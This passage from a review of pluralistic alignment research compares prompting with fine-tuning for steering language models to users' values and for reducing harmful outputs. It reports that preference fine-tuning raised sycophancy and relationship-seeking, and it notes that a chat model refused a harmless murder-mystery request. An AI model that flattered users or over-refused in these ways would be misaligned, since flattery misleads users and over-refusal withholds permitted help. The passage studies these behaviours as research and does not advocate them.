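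When two values really conflict, Jiang and colleagues propose splitting each into a part it shares with the other and a part that clashes, and putting an adjustable weight on the clashing parts. Security and stimulation, for example, might both involve a need to feel capable of dealing with the world. They have not tested this extension and expect that it may still produce compromises. A compromise would suit Ben as a new father, because he holds both values, but it would not settle a disagreement between Ben and Anna, since each would get advice based partly on a value that matters less to them.

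### Handling one value at a time

A system can split the work between several prompts instead of improving a single one. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with few-shot comparative regression, which chooses among existing responses. For each value, a prompt gives the model a definition and five scored examples similar to the request. The model gives its reasons, then scores all the candidate responses side by side. A formula picks the response whose scores are closest to the user's target.

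Suppose the cautious answer to the job question scores 0.9 for security and 0.3 for self-direction, and the bold answer scores 0.2 and 0.9. Anna's target is 1 for security and 0.5 for self-direction. The cautious answer is 0.22 away from it and the bold one 0.89, so she gets the cautious answer. Ben's target is 0.5 and 1. The cautious answer is 0.81 away from it and the bold one 0.32, so he gets the bold answer. The model scores each answer once, and those scores can be reused for every later user.

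Adams and colleagues built two benchmarks from existing data. One uses the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of moral questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit with replies from chatbots, which people had labelled for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The other uses HelpSteer2, which has two responses to each request, rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A choice counts as correct if the response's human labels are the closest to the target. For targets with between one and all of the attributes, the average accuracy was:

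| Benchmark and model | Whole target in one prompt | One attribute at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions, Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

With the whole target in one prompt, accuracy fell as the number of attributes grew, and on HelpSteer2 it dropped to chance (50%) when the target named all five. This is good independent evidence for the bottleneck because it relies on human labels and a different task. Scoring one attribute at a time also became less accurate with more attributes but stayed above chance. Adding examples of correct choices to the single prompt made little difference, so the improvement seems to come from separating the attributes.

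The separation also reduced the models' tendency to choose responses that were high on every attribute. A prompt describing a low target did not fully overcome this tendency, which is a problem for a user who wants a short, simple answer. But most of the accuracies are still below 60%, and the method can't help if none of the candidate responses suits the user.

Other systems go beyond prompting and write a separate response for each perspective, then combine them. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) adds a pool of smaller language models, each trained on text from a particular community. These models generate comments on the request, and a larger model summarises all the comments for Overton pluralism or uses the relevant one for steerable pluralism. For distributional pluralism, the larger model gives a probability for each answer based on each comment separately,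 and the system combines these probabilities across the communities.

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses activation steering in place of trained community models. The system picks six relevant values from a list of 31, steers a model towards one value at a time to produce six comments, and passes these to a main model. The comments are kept separate because steering a model towards several values during one response makes its behaviour unstable and weakens each value.

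On health questions, with ChatGPT as the main model, VISPA's answers covered 34.9% of the relevant values, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT alone and 18.1% for Modular Pluralism. Modular Pluralism did worse than the main model alone for six of the seven models tested. Ethos, a prompt-only method that asks one model to speak as several personas, came closer to VISPA. On a general benchmark with Llama 2 13B, Ethos covered 30.0% of values and VISPA 30.3%, while Ethos took a requested perspective correctly 37.7% of the time and VISPA 37.3%. VISPA was clearly better only at matching how often people give each answer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from producing the perspectives separately, which prompts can also do.

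### Choosing examples for a group

When groups have different values, a system can give each group its own examples. It usually retrieves those that resemble the new request. In *Spica*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that a similar example can be a poor guide to a group's values, because the group's members may disagree about it or not care.

SPICA stores requests with several responses and individual people's ratings of them. It chooses examples using similarity and two other measures, stability and contrast. Stability is high when members of a group give the same response similar ratings. Contrast is high when each member rates the various responses very differently. Suppose two members rate a cautious and a bold answer. If both give them 5 and 1, the example is high on both measures and is informative about the group. If one member gives 5 and 1 and the other gives 1 and 5, contrast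 is high but stability is low, because they share no norm. If both give 3 and 3, stability is high but contrast is low, because neither member prefers one answer to the other.

SPICA ranks the stored examples by a weighted sum of semantic distance, stability and contrast. It fits the weights for each group so that the sum predicts how much the group's ratings of a stored example will differ from its ratings of responses to a new request. In the version that worked best, the prompt includes the group's highest-rated and lowest-rated responses as examples of what to do and what to avoid.

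The four groups were religious and non-religious Republicans and Democrats in the United States, with religion measured by regular participation in religious activities. A total of 544 people supplied ratings for 510 requests from PRISM, the collection of conversations that Li and colleagues used to train P-DPO. Another 120 rated the final answers to 75 new requests on a five-point scale. With GPT-4o, the average ratings compared with the same model without examples were:

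| Group | Examples chosen by similarity | SPICA |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

SPICA's examples helped every group a little, whereas ordinary retrieval helped Democrats but made answers slightly worse for Republicans, even though each group's examples came from its own ratings. But the overall improvement was not statistically significant. The gain of 0.16 points over ordinary retrieval was barely significant for non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044) and just missed significance for religious ones (p = 0.051). With four groups tested, one result like this could easily arise by chance. On Llama 3 8B, the benefit was close to zero. The design guaranteed only two ratings per group for each stored example, which is very few for measuring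 agreement within a group, so the method might work better with more ratings.

Consistency among the examples also matters. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a base model guess a group's answers to a set of questions, choosing the combination in which each answer best predicts the others, and used these guesses as examples. On a survey of opinion in different countries, Llama 3.1 70B predicted 71.7% of new answers correctly with the guesses and 71.2% with the real majority answers. Guesses that were just as accurate but less consistent with one another did about eight points worse. However, accuracy rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. In a survey of Americans, it rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. Consistent examples seem to help most when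 a group's views form a pattern that the model already knows.

Both methods give each group its own prompt. When Chen and colleagues pooled all four groups and aimed for their combined preferences, SPICA's extra measures added little beyond similarity. One prompt for everyone can steer the model toward an average or a response that sets out several views, but it can't provide different advice for people who disagree.

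### What LLM judges can show about disagreement

Most of the evidence that one prompt can serve several values comes from LLM judges, and the choice of judge changes the results. Jiang and colleagues repeated GPT-4o's evaluation of PICACO and four rival methods with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge. Across three models and five value sets, PICACO came first outright in 10 of 15 comparisons with GPT-4o as judge but only 6 with DeepSeek. When Gemini was tested on the modern liberalism value set, GPT-4o ranked PICACO first and DeepSeek ranked it fourth of five. GPT-4o may have ranked PICACO higher partly because GPT-4o-mini, from the same family, chose the responses that shaped PICACO's instructions.

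In a small human study, three annotators scored a tenth of GPT-3.5's answers on the Schwartz sets and, like GPT-4o, ranked PICACO first. Their agreement was high, at 0.94 for Confucianism and 0.79 for modern liberalism, where 1 is perfect. But they were judging how strongly an answer expressed a defined value, and people with different values can agree on that. Anna and Ben might both say that an answer strongly expresses self-direction, even if only Ben wants that answer.

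LLM judges can also hide differences in what people want. If Anna rates a bold answer 1 and Ben rates it 5, a judge that gives it 3 matches their average but neither person's rating. In software tasks, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, comparing judges with the pooled human labels often makes the judges appear to match or surpass humans. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. An LLM judge matched the most common label better when three or four people had chosen it than when only two had. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) warns that adding more judges may not help much because their errors are correlated.

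LLM judges pick up some signs of human disagreement. On questions about court opinions, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models were less certain when human annotators were more divided. A judge can also predict what people will say if it is built to. Mahbub and colleagues used such a judge to rate how well answers represented political groups, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. But a judge's uncertainty doesn't reveal who disagrees, and a high overall correlation could hide poor predictions for a small group.

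People's preferences between systems can also be weaker than an LLM judge's. Zheng and colleagues asked two volunteers whether VISPA's or Ethos's response better reflected pluralistic values. The volunteers chose VISPA in 55% of cases and Ethos in 15%, and called the other 30% ties. GPT-4 called fewer ties and favored VISPA more decisively.

For a prompt or method meant to serve several groups, a more useful figure would be the average rating from the least satisfied group's own members. In the GPT-4o experiment by Chen and colleagues, that average was 0.11 points lower with ordinary retrieval than with no examples, and 0.05 points higher with SPICA than with no examples.

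## Whether prompting or fine-tuning suits individual users better

Even in the least satisfied group, the average can hide a member like Ben, so a better test is to give individual people answers made for them. Two studies from 2026 compared prompting and fine-tuning this way, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people liked the fine-tuned models best and the prompted model least. In the other, a short prompt matched a user's values about as well as trained adapters did, and on one model it did much better.

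### Asking the same people two years later

The PRISM dataset contains ratings from 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models in 2023. They also gave details such as their age and employment, and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI model to behave. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of them for a follow-up experiment, PRISM-X. These participants were born in 52 countries, although two in five came from Britain or the United States. Of the group, 92% agreed that their statement from 2023 still represented their preferences.

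Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B with only Meta's post-training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after further training, with DPO, on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- The personalised model learned from the same ratings through P-DPO, which also learns a small set of vectors for each user.
- The prompted model was a Llama with no further training and a description of the user in its system prompt.

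Each person was randomly given one of four versions of the prompted model. The model had either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, and the description contained either demographic details alone or those details plus a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the person's statement, conversations and ratings.

Participants each completed four rounds: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing, which the PRISM conversations had not covered as a separate topic. In each round they typed a request, saw one response from each model and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them out of 100 and said how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

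| Model | First choice | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

If people had chosen at random, each model would have got 25%. The models ranked in the same order on all three measures, and the advantage of fine-tuning did not depend significantly on the topic. In the final rankings, people placed the personalised model above the prompted one about 65% of the time.

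### How little the individual part added

The ratings suggest that about three quarters of the personalised model's lead over the generic one came from training on everyone's pooled preferences. The vectors learned for each user added only 1.5 points out of 100. People ranked the personalised model above the pooled model 51% of the time, which is close to chance, and the gap in first choices was just short of significant after correction for multiple tests.

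So most of what people liked about fine-tuning did not come from personalization. Kirk and colleagues had expected that pooling ratings from people with contradictory preferences might produce a model that suited nobody very well, but it did not. They suggest that people's preferences overlap more than expected, and point out that a pooled model can also learn preferences that go with certain kinds of request. If people who ask about religion tend to want a gentler tone, the model can learn to use one for those questions without knowing who is asking.

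The experiment is hard to use for choosing between a prompt and an adapter for Ben. The personalised model had learned from everyone's ratings and also had information about the user, while the prompted model had only the information about the user. A fairer comparison would have given the pooled model a written profile of the user in its prompt, but the experiment did not test this. That combination would be easy to try and might do as well as P-DPO.

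People were also poor at judging whether a model had information about them. They rated the pooled model about nine points higher than the prompted one for how likely it was to have knowledge of their preferences, although only the prompted one had any information about them. In 79% of rounds, their favourite response was also the one they found most personalised. People seem to assume that a response they like was tailored to them.

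### What held the prompted model back

The prompted model wrote the shortest opening responses, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones. Every extra 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds that someone would choose a response. From these figures we can roughly estimate what length alone would do:

odds compared with the generic model = 1.57^(difference in characters ÷ 100).

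For the prompted model, the length difference of −44 characters gives odds of 0.82, compared with 0.80 in the experiment. For the fine-tuned models, the difference is +49 characters, which gives odds of 1.25, compared with 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one. Length could therefore account for nearly all of the prompted model's penalty and most of the pooled model's lead, but only about half of the personalised model's lead.

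The researchers' own analysis, which controls for length, gives a similar result. The personalised model's lead over the generic one remained significant, the pooled model's lead shrank more, and the prompted model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings was no longer significant. Longer answers can also be better answers, so these adjustments may remove some real differences in quality. But a developer who saw the result could add "write a little more" to the prompt, which is much easier than training a model.

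The size of the prompted model also mattered, in an unexpected direction. People rated the 70B version about six points lower than the 8B version, while the kind of description made a difference of less than one point. Using the regressions in the appendix, one can work out that the prompted 8B model scored about 58 and the generic 8B model about 59. On the same model, then, adding a profile did almost nothing to the ratings, and most of the prompted model's deficit came from the people who got the 70B version. (A footnote in the paper instead gives mean ratings of 52 for demographic prompts and 59 for profiles, which does not fit these regressions.)

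Kirk and colleagues warn that they used small open models and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better on frontier models. Their result is good evidence that pasting a description of the user into a small model's system prompt does not make people like the model more, but it is much weaker evidence about what a carefully written prompt could do.

### Training on approval

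Length explains only part of the fine-tuned models' appeal. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, scored the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63, and specificity (concrete, tailored content) by 0.46. It slightly reduced the models' willingness to take a clear position.

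People gave higher ratings to responses with more of the three traits that fine-tuning had increased. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, each point of sycophancy with 2.3 and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying these by the changes from fine-tuning gives rating gains of about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These estimates are only indicative because they rest on correlations, but they suggest that the largest part of the improvement came from specificity, which is useful to people, and a substantial part from sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which are not.

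People give slightly higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training makes such answers more likely, and people then rate the trained model higher for giving them. If Ben describes his business plan, a model trained this way is a little more likely to call it excellent. He may enjoy that answer and rate it highly, but he would be better off hearing that his savings will run out in March. Personalised training might make this worse, since the model learns from the same person it may be flattering, but the reported effect combines the two fine-tuned models, so it can't confirm this.

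Sycophancy also built up within conversations, as the user and the model each made the other slightly more sycophantic at every turn. When a user's message was one point more sycophantic, the model's next message was on average 0.15 points more sycophantic. The effect of the model on the user was about 0.06 points.

A written profile does not avoid this problem entirely, because the model reading it has usually already had preference training. But using a profile adds no further training on approval. Ben can also write "tell me what could go wrong" in his profile, whereas a model trained on his ratings will not learn that he wants criticism unless he rates critical answers highly.

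### Which methods people find acceptable

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising a model for usefulness, for how much control they would keep and for how comfortable they would feel. Combining the three ratings gives roughly these averages out of 100:

| What the model would learn from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of its answers | 73 |
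| The user's full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

People preferred methods that let them deliberately tell the model something, which averaged 74, to methods that use information about them without their explicit input, which averaged 52. Kirk and colleagues see this as support for P-DPO, because it learns from deliberate ratings. The result supports prompting at least as much, since written instructions scored highest and normally go into a prompt. People disliked having a model profile them, and a developer can build that profiling with either method.

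A value profile is harder to classify. Ben would fill in the questionnaire himself, which is similar to writing instructions, but the result describes his psychology. The survey described psychological characteristics as mood, personality traits or mental health, without mentioning values, so people might be more willing to share their values than the score of 50 suggests.

### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

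Researchers who develop personalisation methods often have a language model play the user, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues checked how well this works by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, statement and self-description, and having it repeat the experiment in that person's place.

When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same order as people had. When they read the real participants' conversations instead, they swapped only the two fine-tuned models, whose scores were almost equal.

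The simulator was much worse at predicting what a particular person would choose. It picked the person's favourite model 40% of the time after reading that person's four conversations, and 32% of the time after holding its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People were not perfectly consistent either, but they gave their highest rating to the model they ranked first in 69% of rounds.

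The simulator's rankings depended partly on the order in which the models were listed. In its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best only 7% of the time. Simulated users wrote polished messages, agreed readily and repeated phrases from their profiles, while real users were terse and informal and hardly ever flattered the model. Simulated users also chose safe topics such as remote work, whereas real users brought up abortion, immigration and recent news as well.

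Li and colleagues also relied on simulated users to test P-DPO. Simulated results can be accurate about which model is better on average but inaccurate about whether it suits a particular user, which is what matters for personalisation.

### Choosing which values to mention

Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether the values in an answer matched the user's values, rather than asking people which answers they liked, on the grounds that people who judge the match themselves will confuse it with other qualities of the answer. PRISM-X participants found the pooled model very personal, which suggests that this worry is justified.

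They started with 959 people in a nationally representative American sample who had completed a questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 refined values. They chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight with each of the 19 values ranked highest. The test questions were requests for advice in which two values conflict. In one, a photographer or writer has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but three elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins depend on their help.

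For each question, the prompt names and defines the two relevant values that the user cares about most, and instructs the model to make its advice consistent with them. It also names up to two relevant values that matter less to the user than average, so that the model gives them less weight. In a separate test, leaving out these less important values lowered the match from 0.363 to 0.295 on the scale explained below.

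The LoRA adapters and the activation steering used the same two values, so the comparison between prompting and training is cleaner than in PRISM-X. The main exception is that only the prompt included the low-priority values.

GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers compared the order of those ratings with the order in the user's profile. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

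ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two orders. Suppose four values bear on the job question and Ben ranks them self-direction, achievement, benevolence, security. An answer that stresses self-direction most, then benevolence, achievement and security has two values out by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A cautious answer that reverses Ben's order scores −1.

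| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Demographic details in the prompt | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 0.343 | – |
| LoRA adapters | 0.377 | 0.249 | – |
| Activation steering and selected values | 0.478 | 0.543 | – |
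| LoRA adapters and selected values | 0.522 | 0.593 | – |

The researchers could only prompt Gemini, because the other methods need access to a model's internals.

Demographic details barely helped any of the three models. Knowing that someone is a 40-year-old man who votes Republican reveals very little about whether he would put independence before security. The full profile helped more, and the selected values helped most, even though they contain less information about the user than the full profile. A model given 19 values and their definitions has to work out which ones matter for the question, and these models were not very good at this. When the system selected the relevant values for them, they improved by 0.08 to 0.14.

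On Llama, the prompt and the adapters did equally well, and combining them worked much better than using either alone. On Qwen, the prompt alone did more than twice as well as the adapters alone, and adding the adapters to the prompt raised the score by only 0.05, compared with 0.15 on Llama. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Qwen may follow explicit instructions better, which leaves less room for other methods to improve the score. This fits the idea that training matters less as models get better at using a prompt, but two models are not enough to establish a trend. The same prompt also had less effect on Gemini than on Qwen, although Gemini is the largest of the three models. The adapters may also have had too little training data, at about 137 pairs of responses for each value.

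### What human readers noticed

The improvement looks smaller when people rate the answers. Fifty-one people each read ten answers, half from the unprompted model and half from the model with the selected values in its prompt. They rated how much each answer emphasised certain values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The two selected values scored 0.19 points higher with the prompt, up from 4.44, while ratings of the other values did not change. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but a user might not notice it.

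Human ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with GPT-4o-mini's, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider substantial for such a subjective judgement. The readers did not rate the values in the adapters' answers, so the evidence that adapters and a prompt work best together comes only from the LLM judge. Its ratings may favour the adapters, because GPT models wrote the scenarios and training responses and labelled the values in them. The adapters could therefore have learned to express self-direction the way GPT models portray and label it. The Gemini test reduces this concern for prompting, but it could not include the adapters.

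Stronger personalisation also seemed to weaken the reasoning. A GPT-4o judge scored from 1 to 5 how well the reasons in each Llama answer supported its advice. The average was 4.0 with no personalisation, 3.8 with the selected values, 3.7 with the adapters and 3.4 with both. Human readers saw a smaller decline, giving 4.1 to the unpersonalised answers, 4.0 to the prompted ones and 3.9 to those with both.

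### Users whose values run against the default

The match was strongest for users who valued the welfare of others and weakest for those who valued self-enhancement, which covers power, status, achievement and wealth. On Qwen, users who most valued concern for all people got a match of 0.61 with the selected values in the prompt, and 0.68 when the adapters were added. For users who most valued dominance over others, the figures were 0.45 and 0.52. Gemini showed a similar gap with the prompt alone, at 0.42 for the first group and 0.26 for the second.

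Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the cause is the models' default behaviour, which is caring and cautious. In the residency example, the user puts achievement and self-direction well ahead of caring for others. The unpersonalised model and the one given the user's demographic details still recommended staying at home, while every method that used the value profile recommended taking the residency.

Selecting values helped most for users whom the model's default suited least. For users who valued dominance, Qwen's match rose from 0.17 with the full profile to 0.45 with the selected values, while for those who valued concern for all people it rose only from 0.52 to 0.61. One explanation is that a model given all 19 values can lean towards those it already favours, and a prompt that names only two leaves it less room to do so. The same weakness affects users with more ordinary ambitions than dominance.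 When the prompt named the selected values, users who put achievement first had the lowest match on Qwen of all 19 groups, at 0.42.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Half of the prompts in PRISM-X contained only demographic details, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh found nearly worthless. The other half added the same general profile to every request, which is closer to the full-profile prompt than to the selected one. PRISM-X therefore tested two weak forms of prompting and found that neither helped.

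Fine-tuning also meant different things in these studies. In PRISM-X, it taught the model what people like in a chatbot's answers, including length, warmth and detail. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's adapters were trained to argue from particular values, without data on what users liked. Neither kind of training substitutes for the other, so Ben might get advice that fits his love of independence but find it curt, or get a friendly, detailed answer that tells him to stay where he is.

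How much a profile of a user's values can change an answer also depends on the request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote requests that contained a conflict of values, and told every model to take a clear side in two to four sentences. Such an answer has to favour some value, so a profile can change it a lot. Everyday requests rarely contain such a conflict. Of 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh classified 92 as requests for personal advice, and only 23 of those contained a clear conflict of values. A profile of Ben's values is therefore no use for most of what he types, while a preference for longer or more specific answers applies almost every time.

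The outcomes are not interchangeable either, since people don't always prefer advice that follows from their values. Neither study measured whether the advice served the user well. On this evidence, a system for Ben could use a model trained on many people's ratings, with some protection against flattery, and add a line to the prompt naming his relevant values when a question calls for it. Neither study tested that combination.

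### How much the user has provided

The amount of data from each user may also affect the choice. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) compared examples in the prompt with a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, using PersonaMem, a benchmark of personalised responses. On one measure, the share of words in common with a reference answer, the adapter scored 0.34 after a single example. The prompt scored 0.25 with one example and only 0.27 with 16.

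On two other scores, by contrast, the adapter was ahead with one example, at about 6 compared with 5, but prompting kept improving and passed 7 with 16 examples. The adapter had reached between 6.2 and 6.5 with four examples. This is the reverse of the usual advice to prompt when there is little data and train when there is a lot. It is also evidence, at least on this benchmark, against the worry that an adapter trained on a handful of examples will overfit.

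Other evidence supports the usual advice. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning helped more when users had longer histories, and improved results beyond what retrieving past records into the prompt achieved alone. It seems safest to conclude that the best method depends on the task and on what counts as success, and that using both often works better than using one.

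### Stronger models and longer use

Both of the main studies trained models with 8 billion parameters, so they can't show how the methods compare on the much larger models that most people use. The evidence on larger models comes from comparing prompts with and without personal information.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether putting personal information in the prompt improves answers. Its 87 participants supplied requests from their ChatGPT history, along with facts, preferences and recent events from their lives. For each request, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine of these "memories" in the prompt and one without any. When the prompt told the model to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time, and saw little difference the rest of the time.

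The average hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

This somewhat supports the expectation that prompting works better on stronger models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is also strong, and its users clearly preferred answers without the memories. The instructions also made a difference. People preferred the answer with memories 43.3% of the time when the prompt told models to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, but only 34.6% of the time when it told them to bring in personal details whenever possible. As with the value profiles, leaving out details irrelevant to the question seems to help.

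The researchers had picked the pairs in which memories changed the answer most, so the results may overstate how much memories help or harm in ordinary use. LLM judges were again unreliable, choosing the answers generated with memories substantially more often than the users did. A developer who relied on such a judge could conclude that adding more about Ben to the prompt always helps.

A single comparison also can't show how personalisation affects people over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations in its prompt, another's had a description of the user based on a survey, and a third's had no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation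 did, although personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information. The trial did not include a fine-tuned model, so it can't show whether people who prefer a slightly more flattering model after two minutes would still prefer it on the fifth day.

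## Whether a prompt can reduce harmful outputs as reliably as training

An answer can match a user's preferences and still harm that user or someone else. Developers therefore want models to refuse some requests no matter who asks, and most train them to do so. The evidence that a prompt could work instead comes largely from Lin and colleagues, whose URIAL prompt achieved high safety scores with base models that had not been trained to refuse requests.

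### Safety scores without post-training

On Lin and colleagues' 200 harmful requests, ChatGPT gave these average safety ratings, where 5 is safest:

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, simple template | 1.57 | – | 1.50 |
| URIAL with one example | – | – | 4.88 |
| URIAL with three examples | 4.29 | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| URIAL with eight examples | 4.97 | 5.00 | – |
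| Post-trained version | 5.00 | 4.75 | 5.00 |

The standard three-example prompt closed most of the gap on the smallest model and nearly all of it on the largest. It also beat Mistral's own post-trained version, which had SFT but no RLHF. The kind of example mattered a lot. Llama 2 7B scored only 1.97 with three plainly written examples and 2.17 with three retrieved for their similarity to the request. Going from three URIAL examples to eight made that model much safer but lowered its scores on the other five qualities.

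The Llama chat models got perfect scores, but this test doesn't measure whether they also refuse harmless requests. Lin and colleagues noticed that the 70B chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

The one-example version is a puzzle, because its only example is about renewable energy and it still scored 4.88. The system prompt, which asks for harmless answers, probably did most of the work. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* tested the parts separately on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge and the same formatting throughout:

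| Added to the formatting | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| System prompt | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Three demonstrations | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| Both | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

Demonstrations reduced harmful outputs more than instructions did at every model size, but the difference shrank as the models grew. A large model seems able to follow a description of harmless behaviour, while a small one needs examples. Adding the system prompt to the demonstrations also lowered the 7B model's helpfulness from 4.29 to 4.05, but did not lower the 70B model's.

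### One sentence of refusal

Only one of URIAL's three demonstrations concerns harm. It asks about torturing a friend, and its answer includes the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request." When the researchers replaced all three answers with GPT-4's, the average safety score fell from 4.97 to 3.50 on the 7B model and from 4.95 to 3.84 on the 13B model. GPT-4's answer to the torture question discouraged revenge and gave sensible advice but did not include a refusal.

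They then added the missing seven-word sentence to GPT-4's answer and changed nothing else. This raised the 7B model's safety score to 3.88, recovering about a quarter of the loss, and the 13B model's to 4.36, recovering nearly half. It made almost no difference to the 70B model, which scored 4.92 without the sentence and 4.93 with it. An explicit refusal clearly helps smaller models, but most of the 7B model's loss must have come from other differences between the two sets of answers, such as their length.

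These averages say little about rare failures. With the original examples, 99 of the 7B model's 100 responses scored 5 and one scored 2. Even a perfect result on 100 requests leaves a lot of room for doubt. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that fails on 3% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 in a test, so a model with a perfect score might still have that failure rate. The same applies to the post-trained models. Tests of this size can show that a prompt makes a very unsafe model mostly safe, but they can't show that prompting is as reliable as training when millions of people use the model.

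### Prompts on top of trained refusals

Most developers would add a safety prompt to a model that has already learned to refuse. Jiang and colleagues tested this case with PICACO, their method for optimising an instruction, using four harmless values: fairness, avoiding toxicity, keeping hazardous information safe, and responsible use. Listing the four values raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 3.89 to 4.03 and left Llama 3.1 8B's almost unchanged, at 3.99. With PICACO's instruction, GPT-3.5 scored 4.17 and Llama 4.11. Modular Pluralism, which adds comments from several community models, did as well as PICACO on GPT-3.5. But these gains are weak evidence about harm, because the scores also include helpfulness and GPT-3.5 had little room to improve on the harmless values.

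The adversarial test is more informative. It compared PICACO with three other methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using requests rewritten to get past a model's refusals. PICACO's instruction made the responses less harmful and more helpful, since the model explained why it couldn't do what the user asked. The test covered only one old model and one kind of attack, but it suggests that a good instruction can reinforce trained refusals when users try to get around them.

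### Training on people's judgements of toxicity

The evidence for training includes a large study of how the choice of raters affects the result. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The responses came from a model without safety training so that raters would see many bad ones. The researchers then used DPO to train adapters for seven models with between 1 and 14 billion weights, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

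Training on everybody's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. How the researchers handled disagreement changed this figure a lot:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

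Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, so requiring full agreement discards most of the data, which may explain the result in the last row. Majority voting and averaging both leave one rating per response, so the amount of data can't explain why majority voting did worse. A more likely reason is that averaging still reflects a minority that found a response very toxic. The reduction was also smaller, at 0.198, when the researchers converted the five-point ratings to yes or no.

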